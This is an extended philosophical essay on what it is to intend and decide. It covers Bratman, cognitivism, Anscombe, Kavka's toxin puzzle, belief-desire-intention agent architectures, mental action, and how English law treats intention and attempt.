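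People have practical reasons for forming intentions in advance. One is that thinking takes time, and the woman cannot redo Tuesday's sums every hour. In the architecture Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed for an agent with limited resources, a major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do. Forming an intention in advance also lets the woman decide calmly at home instead of in the manager's office, and lets her husband make his own plans on the assumption that she will be leaving.

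It is harder to say why a decision should bind the person who made it. Bratman denied that an intention is just one more reason for acting. If it were, a woman who foolishly decided to resign would gain a reason to resign, which might be enough to make resigning sensible. A reason would also be too weak to explain the demand for means, since other reasons can always outweigh it. Bratman first defended these demands by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. Critics replied with a dilemma. If the long-run benefits give her a reason to stick to the plan on this occasion, then intentions create reasons after all. If they don't, Bratman is recommending a habit of acting irrationally because the habit is usually beneficial.

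Bratman later argued that the demands apply to combinations of attitudes. The woman violates them if she intends to resign and believes that this requires a letter but does not intend to write one. She can avoid this combination by giving up her intention to resign. Bratman also argued that consistent plans allow people to govern themselves, and that self-government is valuable in itself. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that intentions are subject to any requirements beyond the ordinary reasons for acting.

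The dilemma is a problem for Bratman's claim that we ought to be consistent planners, but it does little to undermine his description of what changes when someone decides. Spontaneous action is a bigger problem for the planning theory as a general account of intention. If a woman sees a friend across the street and waves, she waves intentionally, but it is unclear what plan she has. Bratman later allowed that some intentional action may involve no intention, and he had already used an example about video games to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do precisely that. His theory seems to describe deciding in advance better than acting spontaneously.

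### Intending as believing

Other philosophers think the missing element is belief. According to cognitivism, intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended versions of this view, as have Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler, writing together. Ordinary speech offers some support. The woman expresses her intention by saying "I'm going to resign", which is also how she would state a prediction. The British philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it".

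Cognitivism could also explain some of Bratman's demands. A woman who intended both to leave on Friday and to lead the six-month project would hold two beliefs that she knows cannot both be true. The demand for means is harder to explain this way. If she believes that she will resign and that she can't do so without a letter, she ought to conclude that she will write one. But as Bratman pointed out, this shows only that she should believe she will write it, not that she should intend to.

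A man may expect to trip over a step without intending to, so cognitivists have to say what distinguishes intentions from other beliefs about what we will do. In Velleman's early account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. People want to know what they are doing, so once the woman expects to resign, she has a motive to resign. Bratman objected that the man who expects to trip should then have the same motive to trip. Setiya avoids the problem by holding that an intention is a belief that guides and motivates action through practical thought, which the expectation of tripping does not do.

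In Davidson's best-known counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that he is getting through to the bottom sheet. If all ten copies are legible, he has made ten copies intentionally, though he did not believe that he was doing it. Setiya describes someone recovering from paralysis who tries to clench a fist behind their back under anaesthetic. They may succeed without being at all sure that they have. Bratman's example is about a future action. A man intends to post some bills on his way to work but, knowing that he is forgetful, does not believe that he will.

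Some cognitivists reply that people in such cases intend only to try. But if just eight copies come out, the man has tried as hard as he meant to and still hasn't done what he intended. The forgetful man may not even believe that he will try. Michael Thompson, an American philosopher who develops Anscombe's ideas, has a better reply for the copier. Someone can be crossing the road even if a car hits them after one step. Similarly, the man can be making ten copies, and know that he is, even if the first attempt fails and he has to go over the letters again. This reply is difficult to extend to the bills, which nobody has started to post.

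Setiya suggests that forming an intention may simply make a person more confident than they would otherwise be that they will act. This accounts for all three cases, but it weakens one of the main attractions of cognitivism. A person can consistently become more confident of each of two incompatible outcomes, as long as they aren't sure of both, so the weaker view no longer explains why the woman must not intend both to leave and to lead the project.

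Cognitivists also have to explain what entitles people to these beliefs. On Tuesday the woman had no good evidence that she would resign on Friday. On Wednesday she decided to, and according to cognitivists she thereby came to believe that she would. Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman answer that she may form the belief if she knows that forming it will make it true. Their critics object that someone at the edge of a chasm might clear it if only he believed he could, and that doesn't seem to entitle him to believe it. Setiya answers that the woman, unlike the man at the chasm, knows how to do what she intends, and that people with such knowledge may sometimes form beliefs about their own actions without prior evidence.

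### Anscombe and knowledge without observation

Many cognitivists start from Anscombe. Her question "Why?" applies only to things that people know they are doing. She called this practical knowledge and held that it does not rest on observation or inference. On Friday morning, the woman knows what she is doing without having to look at the screen, while her husband finds out by looking. The woman may need to check that the email has gone, and Anscombe conceded that observation often contributes to what people know about their actions, but she claimed that their knowledge goes beyond what observation could support.

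Anscombe did not think we could guarantee that people always know what they are doing by saying that whatever they think they are doing is what they "really" do, in the intentional sense. She called this a "false avenue of escape". The carbon copier also seems to be a problem for her view, if the most he knows is that he is trying. Thompson's point about actions in progress is partly a defence of that view.

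Anscombe differs most from Velleman over how people arrive at this knowledge. Velleman treats practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning, which people use to find out what is true. Anscombe thinks the two have different forms. The woman concludes "I'm resigning on Friday" by thinking about what makes resigning worthwhile, such as her health and her evenings, rather than by collecting evidence about how she is likely to behave. Davidson regarded this difference as the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief. It does not refute the view that intention involves belief, but anyone who holds that view needs to explain why such different reasons can support the same state.

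Anscombe also saw no sharp distinction between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it" as answers to the question "Why?". Thompson developed this into a theory that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. On this view, when the woman makes up her mind on Wednesday, she begins to resign rather than adding a mental state to her plan, which is why she can say "I am resigning" in the present tense.

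Thompson's theory has difficulty with mistakes. A man who intends to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turn. He can no longer take the shortest route, so it is strange to say that he is on the way to doing so. But we can explain why he is hurrying down the wrong street only by mentioning his intention to take the shortest route. Other intentions don't correspond to any single action. If someone intends to have either dessert or wine with dinner, but not both, it is hard to say what they have begun to do. These cases favour the more common view that an intention is a state of the person, but they don't refute Anscombe's claims about practical knowledge.

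### The toxin puzzle

If the fiat were an inner command, people could issue it whenever it suited them. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described a case that tests this idea. A billionaire offers a man one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention at midnight. If he does, the money will be in his account by 10 a.m., hours before he is due to drink, and he can keep it even if he then changes his mind.

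The man would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but he realises that being ill won't make him one. By the afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. He will then have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. Because he can foresee this before midnight, he cannot intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

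His family suggest solutions. He could hire a hitman to kill him if he fails to drink, or sign away everything he owns to his least favourite political party on the same condition. Either would give him a reason to drink, but the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and mutters over and over that he will drink the toxin.

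Kavka thought it better to see intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. He concluded that they are not inner performances or orders to oneself, because then the man could intend to drink just by giving himself the order at midnight. The billionaire's offer of a million dollars gives the man a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Intentions, Kavka wrote, are "only partly volitional", because our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend much as our evidence constrains what we can believe.

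People can sometimes choose their intentions, despite the puzzle. When the woman has equally good reasons for resigning in the morning and in the afternoon, she can just pick one. Kavka mentioned an exception, the rare person who takes pride in never breaking a promise to himself. He could promise himself to drink, and would then have a reason to keep the promise when the afternoon came. Everyone else fails to form the intention because they can see in advance that they will have no reason to drink.

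Cognitivists can explain the puzzle easily, since the man cannot believe that he will drink if he knows that he will have every reason not to. Davidson can say that the man cannot judge drinking desirable. The puzzle seems harder for Bratman, because he justified intentions by their usefulness, and this intention would be worth a million dollars. He can reply that intentions are justified by the usefulness of planning in general, and that people hardly have a plan if they expect to abandon it as soon as the time comes.

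In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the result was an irrational one. Wapner considers this failure instructive about both intention and modelling. By Kavka's argument, a model may go wrong if it treats "intend" and "drink" as independent moves, because it then allows a combination that the man cannot choose: intending to drink while expecting not to.

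### Intention as a persistent goal

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up Bratman's ideas because they wanted machines that would persist with their tasks despite distractions but give up hopeless ones. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out when an agent may drop a goal. They meant their principles as both a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action.

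They took belief and goal as basic and defined intention in terms of them. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition of a persistent goal. With slight changes of notation, an agent x has a persistent goal that p if:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always". BEFORE(q, r) means that r will not come true unless q comes true first. In words, x has the goal that p become true later, x believes that p is not true now, and x will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. The last condition expresses the commitment. An agent can only have goals it believes are possible, which is similar to Schutz's requirement that a project be practicable.

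To intend an action a is then to have a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark indicates a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the woman had clicked "send" while trying to save a draft, she would have sent the letter without believing that she was about to, so she would not have fulfilled an intention to send it.

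van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, tell a story that we can use to try out the definition. Bobby is a household robot, modelled on one called Willie in Cohen and Levesque's paper. Its owner sends it to the shop for beer. On the way it meets the owner's partner, who tells it to go home and clean, and just as it is about to start mopping, a friend asks it to clear the snow off a car. It does each new thing that anyone asks and finishes none of them.

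When the robot sets out, its goal is that there be beer in the house, and it believes (that is, its stored information includes) that there is none. A robot with a persistent goal would not drop the errand until it believed either that there was beer in the house or that there never would be. When the partner interrupts, the robot believes neither, so it would carry on. It could stop if a neighbour brought a crate of beer, or if it learned that nobody would ever sell beer again. If the neighbour brings the beer, the goal is achieved even though the robot has not fetched anything, which is why Cohen and Levesque distinguish a persistent goal that something be the case from an intention to do something.

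The manufacturer then updates the robot so that it no longer drops its commitments. The owner asks it to buy ingredients and cook dinner for 7 p.m. The shop closes at 5 p.m., and the robot leaves as late as it can to keep its schedule free. It has to wait at an open bridge and reaches the shop minutes after closing time. The robot has satisfied Cohen and Levesque's condition, since it kept its goal until success was impossible. It was committed to cooking dinner but not to buying the food at any particular time.

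Van Zee and colleagues therefore represent an intention as an action paired with a time. They also rule out intending an action while believing that its conditions will be missing. This is weaker than Bratman's requirement that people intend the necessary means. Suppose the robot can afford groceries or cleaning equipment but not both, and could rob a bank between the two purchases. One odd result of the weaker requirement is that the robot may consistently intend to buy both, and its intentions may imply that it will rob the bank, even if it would do anything to avoid robbery.

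Creel and colleagues also respond to objections from the computer scientist Munindar Singh. One is that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row on Cohen and Levesque's definition, because an agent can have a persistent goal of having done something only if it believes that it has not just done it. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an expected result. For example, a lumberjack who strikes a tree repeatedly intends each strike to deepen the cut.

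Researchers still don't agree on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who wrote a standard textbook, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

### The decision loop

Programmers turned these ideas into belief-desire-intention software. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a system with three kinds of state. Its beliefs represent its information, its desires represent what motivates it, and its intentions represent what it has settled on through deliberation. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they had endorsed Bratman's claim that intentions have a role of their own. They treated intention as basic, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of belief and goal.

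A typical program of this kind repeats the following steps:

1. Take in new information and update the beliefs.
2. List the options that are open, given the beliefs and the existing intentions.
3. Choose among the options and add the chosen ones to the intentions.
4. Find or extend a plan for each intention, and carry out the next step.
5. Delete any intention that the beliefs show to be achieved or impossible, and start again.

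If the household robot ran this loop, its owner's request would give it the option of fetching beer. Once the robot added this to its intentions, it would look for a route to the shop and take the first few steps. When the partner told it to clean, cleaning would become a new option, but the robot would keep the errand as an intention until step 5 removed it.

Planning is a separate job from choosing what to plan for. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) explain in their lecture slides that a planner takes an intention, a list of possible actions and a description of the environment, and produces a sequence of actions. The robot Shakey used an early planner, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. If a planner worked out three routes to the shop, the robot would follow only one, and the other two would be like Schutz's projects without a fiat. When the program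 adopts a route, it stores the route among its intentions, and the rules for carrying out and deleting intentions then apply to it.

The rule for deleting intentions determines how readily the robot gives them up. Rao and Georgeff distinguished several kinds of commitment. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. With single-minded commitment, it also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and with open-minded commitment, it gives up if it no longer has the goal. They described agents that follow Cohen and Levesque's basic definition as "fanatically" committed. If the woman were like this, she would have to resign on Friday even if her manager, the only reason she wanted to leave, resigned on Thursday. Cohen and Levesque allowed a weaker, "relativized" commitment, which lapses when the agent no longer believes in the reason for it. This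 is closer to what Bratman meant by resisting reconsideration, since he never thought sensible people keep their plans whatever happens.

### Monday's daydream and Wednesday's resolve

On all of these accounts, the woman does not intend to resign on Monday, but the accounts give different reasons. James would say that other ideas keep the thought of resigning from having any effect, and that she hasn't consented to it in spite of them. According to Davidson, she has not yet judged without qualification that resigning is the thing to do. For Bratman, the daydream doesn't settle anything, so she can imagine handing in her notice and then consistently agree to lead the six-month project. Cognitivists would point out that she doesn't believe she is going to resign. If someone asked her "Why are you resigning?", she would reject the question, in Anscombe's sense, by saying that she isn't. In Cohen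 and Levesque's terms, she can drop the idea when the train reaches her station, even though she has not resigned and still could.

The accounts disagree more seriously about people who decide but doubt themselves. Suppose that on Wednesday evening the woman tells her husband she will resign on Friday, but privately thinks she has an even chance of losing her nerve. If intending requires outright belief, she has at most resolved to try. On Setiya's weaker version, she intends to resign as long as deciding has made her more confident of resigning than she was on Tuesday. She can answer Anscombe's question clearly, since she can say why she is resigning, although she may hesitate to say that she knows she will. Bratman would say she has decided, whatever she thinks of her chances, if on Thursday she turns down the project, works on the letter and stops asking herself whether to go.

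Bratman's answer seems best here, because people who distrust themselves still make decisions, and their distrust often leads them to take precautions. She might ask her husband to sit with her on Friday morning while she sends the letter, which would make little sense if she had not yet decided to send it. But Kavka's puzzle shows that she could not have formed this intention simply by telling herself to. She needed to see something in resigning that made it worth doing. A colleague might have pictured the same scene on the same train every morning for ten years and know the whole speech by heart. But if he has never found out how much notice he has to give, and has just booked next summer's leave, he is still daydreaming.

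## Whether thinking something through is itself an action

Schutz counted solving a mathematical problem in one's head as a performance, because the solver intends to carry it through. By the same standard, when a woman drafts a resignation letter in her head, that is also a performance. But she can't choose a phrase before it occurs to her, because she would already have to be thinking of it. Her opening sentence, for example, simply occurs to her on the walk home. If every phrase comes to her this way, it is hard to say what her action consists of.

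Few philosophers now deny that people can act in their minds. They disagree about how much of mental life consists of actions, according to Antonia Peacocke in *Mental Action*. She distinguishes what a person does from what happens in some part of the mind. For example, the visual system combines separate features into the appearance of a single object, but the person doesn't control this and may be unaware of it. Adding 67 and 78 is a better candidate for something a person does.

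Late in his career, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle came to hold an intermediate view. According to Peacocke, he accepted that some thinking is doing, but thought that a full description would present it as practice or preparation for something the person might do outwardly. This fits the woman's drafting, since she means to type the letter on Friday. It is a worse fit for a man who multiplies two numbers in his head to pass the time in a waiting room and will never use the answer.

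### The regress of acts of will

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued against the theory that an act, whether of thinking or anything else, is voluntary because an inner act of will, or volition, comes before it. If the volition is itself voluntary, then an earlier volition must come before it, and another before that, so nobody could ever begin. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make anything else voluntary. Ryle added that people never report how many volitions they performed before lunch, or whether they found them difficult.

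Defenders of volitions can stop the regress by saying that a volition is voluntary by its nature, without an earlier act of will. Hugh McCann argued in 1974 that volition is the one basic action of the will, which makes all other actions possible. But if one kind of event can be voluntary in this way, we need a reason why adding two numbers or lifting a finger can't be. Ryle's regress takes away much of the motive for believing in volitions, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

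In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Pamela Hieronymi (2013) finds a similar regress in a more recent view, held by many philosophers, that people are responsible for what they do because they can reflect on themselves and change what they find. Changing oneself in this way looks like another intentional action, so it cannot explain how anyone comes to be responsible for intentional actions. The same problem arises if we say that the woman's drafting is an action because she selects her thoughts. Selecting them would be further thinking, and we would have to ask what made that an action.

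### Strawson's dart

In *Mental ballistics*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2003) argued that people do very little when they think. He compared thoughts to ballistic missiles, which nobody steers after launch. Someone who wants to imagine a spangled pink elephant has to start with that description and then wait for the imagination to supply the picture. Similarly, a man who throws a dart does not perform a further action when it enters the board, and someone who plants a tree does not perform its growth.

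In another example, Strawson announces that he is about to think something, although he doesn't yet know what. He then thinks that swifts live their lives on the wing. He means to produce some thought or other, but he has no control over which. He treats deliberation the same way. The considerations for and against an option come to mind automatically, and sometimes people can't stop them. The decision that follows is a kind of reflex, though a rational one. In his view, people only do the preparation, and "the rest is waiting". They set their minds to a problem, drag their attention back when it strays, or clear their heads so that something can come.

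Strawson relied partly on how thinking feels to him. George Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, doubts that this is good evidence, because people's beliefs can affect how much control they feel they have. People normally perceive the interval between a voluntary movement and its effect as shorter than it is, which psychologists take as a sign that they feel in control. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues (2014) in which this effect was weaker in participants who had just read an essay against free will. Strawson's feeling of passivity may similarly come from his theory. However, the experiment involved bodily movements, and the same doubt applies to people who feel that they actively produce their thoughts, since that feeling may also come from their beliefs.

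The more important argument is that we control the results of thinking only indirectly, by doing something else. Seli replies that the same is true of raising an arm, since nerves and muscles carry out the movement and nobody controls them one by one. Requiring thinkers to know in advance exactly what they will think would also be unreasonable, because a person who already knew that 288 divided by 12 is 24 would not need to work it out.

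Wayne Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, points out that this argument would exclude even the preparation from counting as action. According to Strawson, setting one's mind to a problem may involve silently repeating key words, rehearsing inferences and refreshing images, which are the kinds of thing he had just excluded. The argument would also exclude bodily action, because someone who reaches for a glass doesn't choose the path of the hand or the force of the grip. If an event stopped being an action whenever much of its detail was automatic, hardly any actions would be left.

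This shows that the argument proves too much, but it doesn't follow that thinking is an action. A tree's growth is not something the gardener does. I think the difference would have to be whether the person can correct the process along the way. Peacocke describes someone reciting the American pledge of allegiance in imagination, who goes back if a wrong word slips in. Someone adding 67 and 78 can notice that they forgot to carry the one. Such thinking is like throwing a series of darts and adjusting one's aim after each. Strawson's example of the swifts is like throwing a single dart without a target, so it isn't surprising that he finds little action in it.

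### Seven animals beginning with "g"

The difficulty with the woman's phrases is general. To intend to think of a gnu, a person must have gnus in mind, and then they are already thinking of one. So it seems nobody can set out to have a particular thought that they aren't already having.

In "Mental Action: A Case Study" (2009), the American philosopher Alfred Mele considers the task of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". A man who tries this might immediately think of goat, goose and gorilla, then stop and picture a zoo, which gives him giraffe and gazelle. He keeps his attention on the task and counts silently until gerbil and gnu complete the list. He never intended to think of a gnu, but he did try to bring it about that he thought of seven suitable names, and he succeeded.

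Mele applies the distinction to memory. Seli reports that when Mele tries to recall what he had for dinner on a certain day, he asks himself what else he did that day, hoping to prompt the memory. In his view, remembering is never an action, but bringing it about that one remembers can be. Similarly, people cannot fall asleep the way they can sit down, but they can get themselves to sleep by turning off the light and lying still.

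Peacocke counts more thinking as intentional. Someone choosing a name for a dog might set out to think of a first name and think of "Freddie". Peacocke holds that this thought can be intentional as the thinking of a first name, even if the person did not intend to think of "Freddie" in particular, because an act can be intentional under one description and not under another, as in Davidson's burglar example. Context also affects what is being thought. Because the person had settled that any name they came up with would be a candidate, thinking of "Freddie" is already thinking of it as a possible name for the dog. If the same word ran through someone's head on a bus, the thought would not have that content.

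Mele and Peacocke agree that the person has done something intentionally, but disagree about whether the name coming to mind is part of what was done intentionally. Wu suggests that there may be no real conflict if "bringing it about" covers the whole search and not just the preparation for it. He notes that people can intend to remember a man's name but can't intend to remember it as "John", because they would then have remembered it already. Peacocke's description seems more natural to me because we talk this way about bodily actions, as when we say that an angler caught a trout intentionally without having had that particular trout in mind.

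Sometimes, though, remembering merely happens. A woman gives up trying to recall an actor's name, and it comes to her the next morning in the shower. Her earlier effort may have helped cause this, but by then she was no longer trying to recall anything.

### Attention and automatic detail

Wu's own theory explains why so much of an action can be automatic. At any moment, a person could attend to many things and respond to each of them in many ways. Wu calls the need to settle on one thing and one response to it the Many-Many Problem. For example, a mathematics student in an exam has thousands of propositions in her memory. When she recalls the axiom she needs, she could use it in her proof, consider how to typeset it or put it in a song. She uses it in her proof because her intention to solve the problem influences both what she recalls and what she does with it.

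He defines control in terms of this influence. Let Φ stand for a type of action, such as proving a theorem. A person's Φ-ing is controlled with respect to Φ if and only if, in doing it, they carry out a solution to the relevant Many-Many Problem, given their intention to Φ. Otherwise it is automatic with respect to Φ. The same event can therefore be controlled in one respect and automatic in another. A pianist who has mastered a piece controls the playing of it, while the fingering has become automatic. Someone who imagines a pink elephant controls the fact that it is a pink elephant, but it may be standing on one foot without their having intended that. A person is merely passive only when an event is automatic with respect to everything they could be said to be doing.

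Wu treats the selection that solves the problem as a form of attention. He borrows the idea from William James, who described attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. The student's selecting is part of her recalling, much as moving her fingers is part of tying her shoelaces, so she doesn't have to perform it separately. She doesn't look over a row of axioms and pick one, since most of them never become conscious.

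Paying attention may itself involve several kinds of action. Brent (2018) lists six, including focusing on something, keeping the focus there, shifting it and removing a thought from the mind. He also includes noticing that one's attention has strayed, but it is doubtful that this is an action. A person whose attention has strayed can hardly be watching for the moment they notice, so noticing seems to happen to them, although bringing their attention back is something they do.

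Mind-wandering is a harder case. Peter Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, compares it to strolling aimlessly round an unfamiliar city. The stroll as a whole has no goal, but each turn is an action. He thinks the turns of a wandering mind are actions too, because they result from unconscious decisions to redirect attention to whatever seems more relevant to the person's concerns. In his view, they feel passive only because people are unaware of what prompted them. But the walker can usually say why she turned left, perhaps to read a shop sign, while the daydreamer on Monday's train can only guess why her thoughts moved from her manager's face to a holiday in Wales. By Anscombe's test, the walker's turn is intentional and the daydreamer's isn't. Carruthers could accept this and say that some actions are not intentional, but he would then be using a broader notion of action than the one by which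 Thursday's drafting counts as a performance.

### Two kinds of control over one's own mind

People also control what they believe and intend, but not in the way they control their hands. A man can raise his hand because someone offers him ten pounds to do it, but he can't believe that it is Christmas Day in exchange for the money. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of control.

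She calls the first evaluative control. A man who thinks that the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes learns that he will have to leave in the rush hour. He changes his belief by reconsidering how long the drive will take. To answer that question is to have the belief, so he doesn't need a further step to adjust the belief to his conclusion. The second, managerial control, is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups. A woman who can't sleep for worrying whether her friends got home through a storm has a reason to want to believe that they are safe. She can telephone them, but if they answer, she gets the belief only because she now has evidence that it is true.

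People can't believe something at will, because a reason for wanting a belief is not a reason for thinking it true. Suppose a man's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and he is a terrible liar. He has an excellent reason to want to believe that the butler is innocent. But recognising this only leads him to believe that the belief would be useful, when he needs to believe that the butler is innocent.

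Hieronymi holds that intentions work in the same way. People form an intention by settling whether to do something, and they can't form it merely because it would be useful to have. A government might see that an intention to retaliate would deter attack but see no reason to retaliate if an attack came. It could still give itself the intention indirectly, for instance by rigging its bombs to explode at home unless it launched them. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the man's family suggest the same kind of solution, which is to hire a hitman.

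One of Hieronymi's examples is less convincing. A boss wants an employee to intend to finish a job by the end of the day, but cares only about the intention, not the job. Hieronymi says the employee can decide to do the job simply in order to have the intention. But once the boss is satisfied, the employee seems to have no more reason to do the job than Kavka's man has to drink the toxin. It is easier to imagine the employee intending to do the job, perhaps because finishing a job is rarely as unpleasant as a day of illness and there is usually some other reason to do it.

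### What happens in deliberation

On Tuesday night the woman lies in the bath and asks herself whether to resign. The question may have occurred to her unintentionally, but she takes it up when she could have put it off until the weekend. She turns to the money. She tries to recall her rent, and the amount comes to mind. So does the humiliating meeting in the spring, which she didn't mean to think about, and she puts it aside for now. After a while she notices that she has been considering only the disadvantages of leaving, and makes herself think about staying another five years.

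On Wu's account, she controls this process insofar as it is deliberation about whether to resign, while most of the particular thoughts are automatic. Strawson was right that she doesn't summon each consideration, but she has raised the question, kept the options in mind and corrected a bias in how she was weighing them, all as parts of one extended action. If thoughts of the rent and the meeting had just kept coming back against her will, she would have been worrying, not deliberating.

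It is harder to say whether she does the deciding. Mele thinks she does. According to Peacocke, he regards a decision as a momentary act of forming an intention, which people perform without doing anything else to bring it about. Carruthers thinks that decisions are passive. He describes an experiment in which people watch moving dots and press one key if most drift right and another if most drift left. On the model he favours, activity representing each option builds up in the brain, and the decision is one option's reaching a threshold. This takes no time and nobody controls it, so he concludes that it isn't an action.

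Neither feature seems enough to establish this. Crossing the finishing line also takes no time, but a runner who crosses it first has won the race, which is what she was trying to do. A reader also asked Carruthers whether the mechanism for judging dots is the mechanism for deciding in general. The people in the experiment had already accepted the instructions, so they had settled what counted as a reason for pressing each key, but the woman in the bath has to work out how much her evenings matter compared with her salary.

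Wu assumes that nobody can intend to decide in favour of a particular option, though he thinks the matter difficult. If the woman intended on Tuesday to decide on resigning, she would already have decided. He therefore treats the decision as the automatic end of an action that she controls. This seems right but incomplete. She can intend to decide by Wednesday whether to resign, and she does that intentionally. But "automatic" wrongly suggests that the decision merely happens to her. On Hieronymi's account, she answers a question when she decides, and anyone may ask for her reasons. Deciding is therefore something she does, although she can't do it at will the way she can raise her hand.

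Deciding is more like an ordinary act when reasons don't settle the matter, as when the woman picks Friday morning over Friday afternoon. Mele's description fits this case well.

### Whether thoughts leave a trace

Schutz thought that covert performance, unlike working, can be cancelled. Someone dissatisfied with a calculation in their head can cancel it and start again; "nothing will have changed in the outer world", and no vestige of the process will remain. A person who has changed something by working may be able to change it back, but they can't undo the fact that they changed it.

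Thinking something through can leave a trace in the person. Someone who has got a sum wrong may make the same slip again because they remember the first attempt. A man who has guessed the murderer in a detective story can't go back to reading it as if he hadn't. By Schutz's own memory test for conduct, a calculation that left no trace would have the same status as a knee jerk.

Thinking can also change what people are disposed to do. Peacocke notes that mental actions, like bodily ones, improve with practice, so a person who does sums in their head every day gets better at them even if they never use the answers. Similarly, an employee who broods over an insult every night for a month will probably get angry more easily in the next meeting.

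Resolutions have the clearest lasting effects. In *The Will*, Carruthers describes a student who intends to study for a test but is tempted by a video game. His intention directs his attention and memory towards the test, so that he starts wondering where he left the textbook. It also suppresses competing plans to some degree. The woman's decision on Wednesday would have such effects even if she told nobody. She could reverse it before breakfast, but she could not make it true that she had never decided. Schutz says much the same of deeds, which people can only counteract.

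Schutz could fall back on the claim that thoughts leave the outer world as it was, but this needs care, since brains are in the outer world and memories involve changes to them. He seems to need a claim about effects on other people instead. Until the woman speaks or writes, nobody has lost or relied on anything because of her decision. Once she has sent the email, her manager may start looking for a replacement, and she can't stop that by changing her mind. This is a real difference between most thoughts and most deeds, but not a sharp one, because a man who moves a chess piece while playing against himself and then moves it back has worked, in Schutz's sense, without affecting anybody else.

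### Responsibility for thoughts

Schutz inferred that, morally and legally, "I am responsible for my deeds but not for my thoughts". How far this is true depends on the sense of "responsible", and Hieronymi (2019) distinguishes several in *Agency and Responsibility*. In one of them, someone who is responsible for a mess may have to clean it up or pay a fine. Schutz's claim is plausible in this sense, because thoughts that affect nobody leave no mess.

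People also hold one another responsible by resenting what others do, or being grateful for it. The philosopher Peter Strawson, Galen's father, called resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes and held that they respond to the quality of a person's will. A driver may be annoyed to find a nail in his tyre, but he will resent it if somebody slashed the tyre on purpose. Hieronymi counts a person's beliefs, concerns and contempt for others as part of their will, along with their intentions. Suppose the woman's manager has always treated her fairly but admits, years later, that he thought she was stupid because of her accent. She may resent that, even though he never acted on it.

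On Hieronymi's account, people are answerable for some attitudes that aren't actions and that they couldn't produce at will. She would agree that the manager didn't choose to feel contempt, because nobody could. If he could adopt contempt at will, for instance because it was useful in negotiations, it would no longer express what he found contemptible. But his contempt is still his view of the woman he feels it for, and she can ask him to justify it, as she couldn't ask him to justify a headache.

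People aren't answerable for everything that passes through their minds. A commuter on a railway platform may suddenly picture himself pushing a stranger onto the line. If the image horrifies him and he turns away from it, it doesn't express any view he has about the stranger. But if he returns to the scene every evening, adds details and enjoys it, then by Mele's account and Wu's he is doing something, and he can't excuse himself by saying that the picture just came to him. People may disagree about how bad this is when he has no intention of hurting anyone.

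The law is closer to Schutz, since it doesn't normally punish people for what they only think. England's Treason Act of 1351 made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the death of the king, but required proof by an open deed. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person in England who intends to commit an offence is guilty of attempting it only if they do something "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had been found in a school lavatory block with a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about what he intended, but it quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil.

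Once someone has acted, however, the thought behind the act can determine which crime it is. In England, a killing is murder if the killer intended to kill or cause serious injury, and may be manslaughter or no crime if they did not. For attempted murder, where nobody dies, only an intention to kill is enough. Conspiracy can require nothing more than agreeing to commit a crime, but people can reach an agreement only by communicating, which Schutz counted as working.

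Legal systems differ over whether abandoning an attempted crime is a defence. If a man in England hands his uncle a poisoned drink and then knocks it away in remorse, he is still guilty of attempted murder, although a court may give him a lighter sentence. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for the states, he would have a defence if his change of heart was voluntary and complete.

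## What makes a bodily movement an intentional action

A man who knocks a poisoned drink out of his uncle's hand does something he would not have done if a waiter had bumped his arm and made it swing in the same way. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked more generally what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it.

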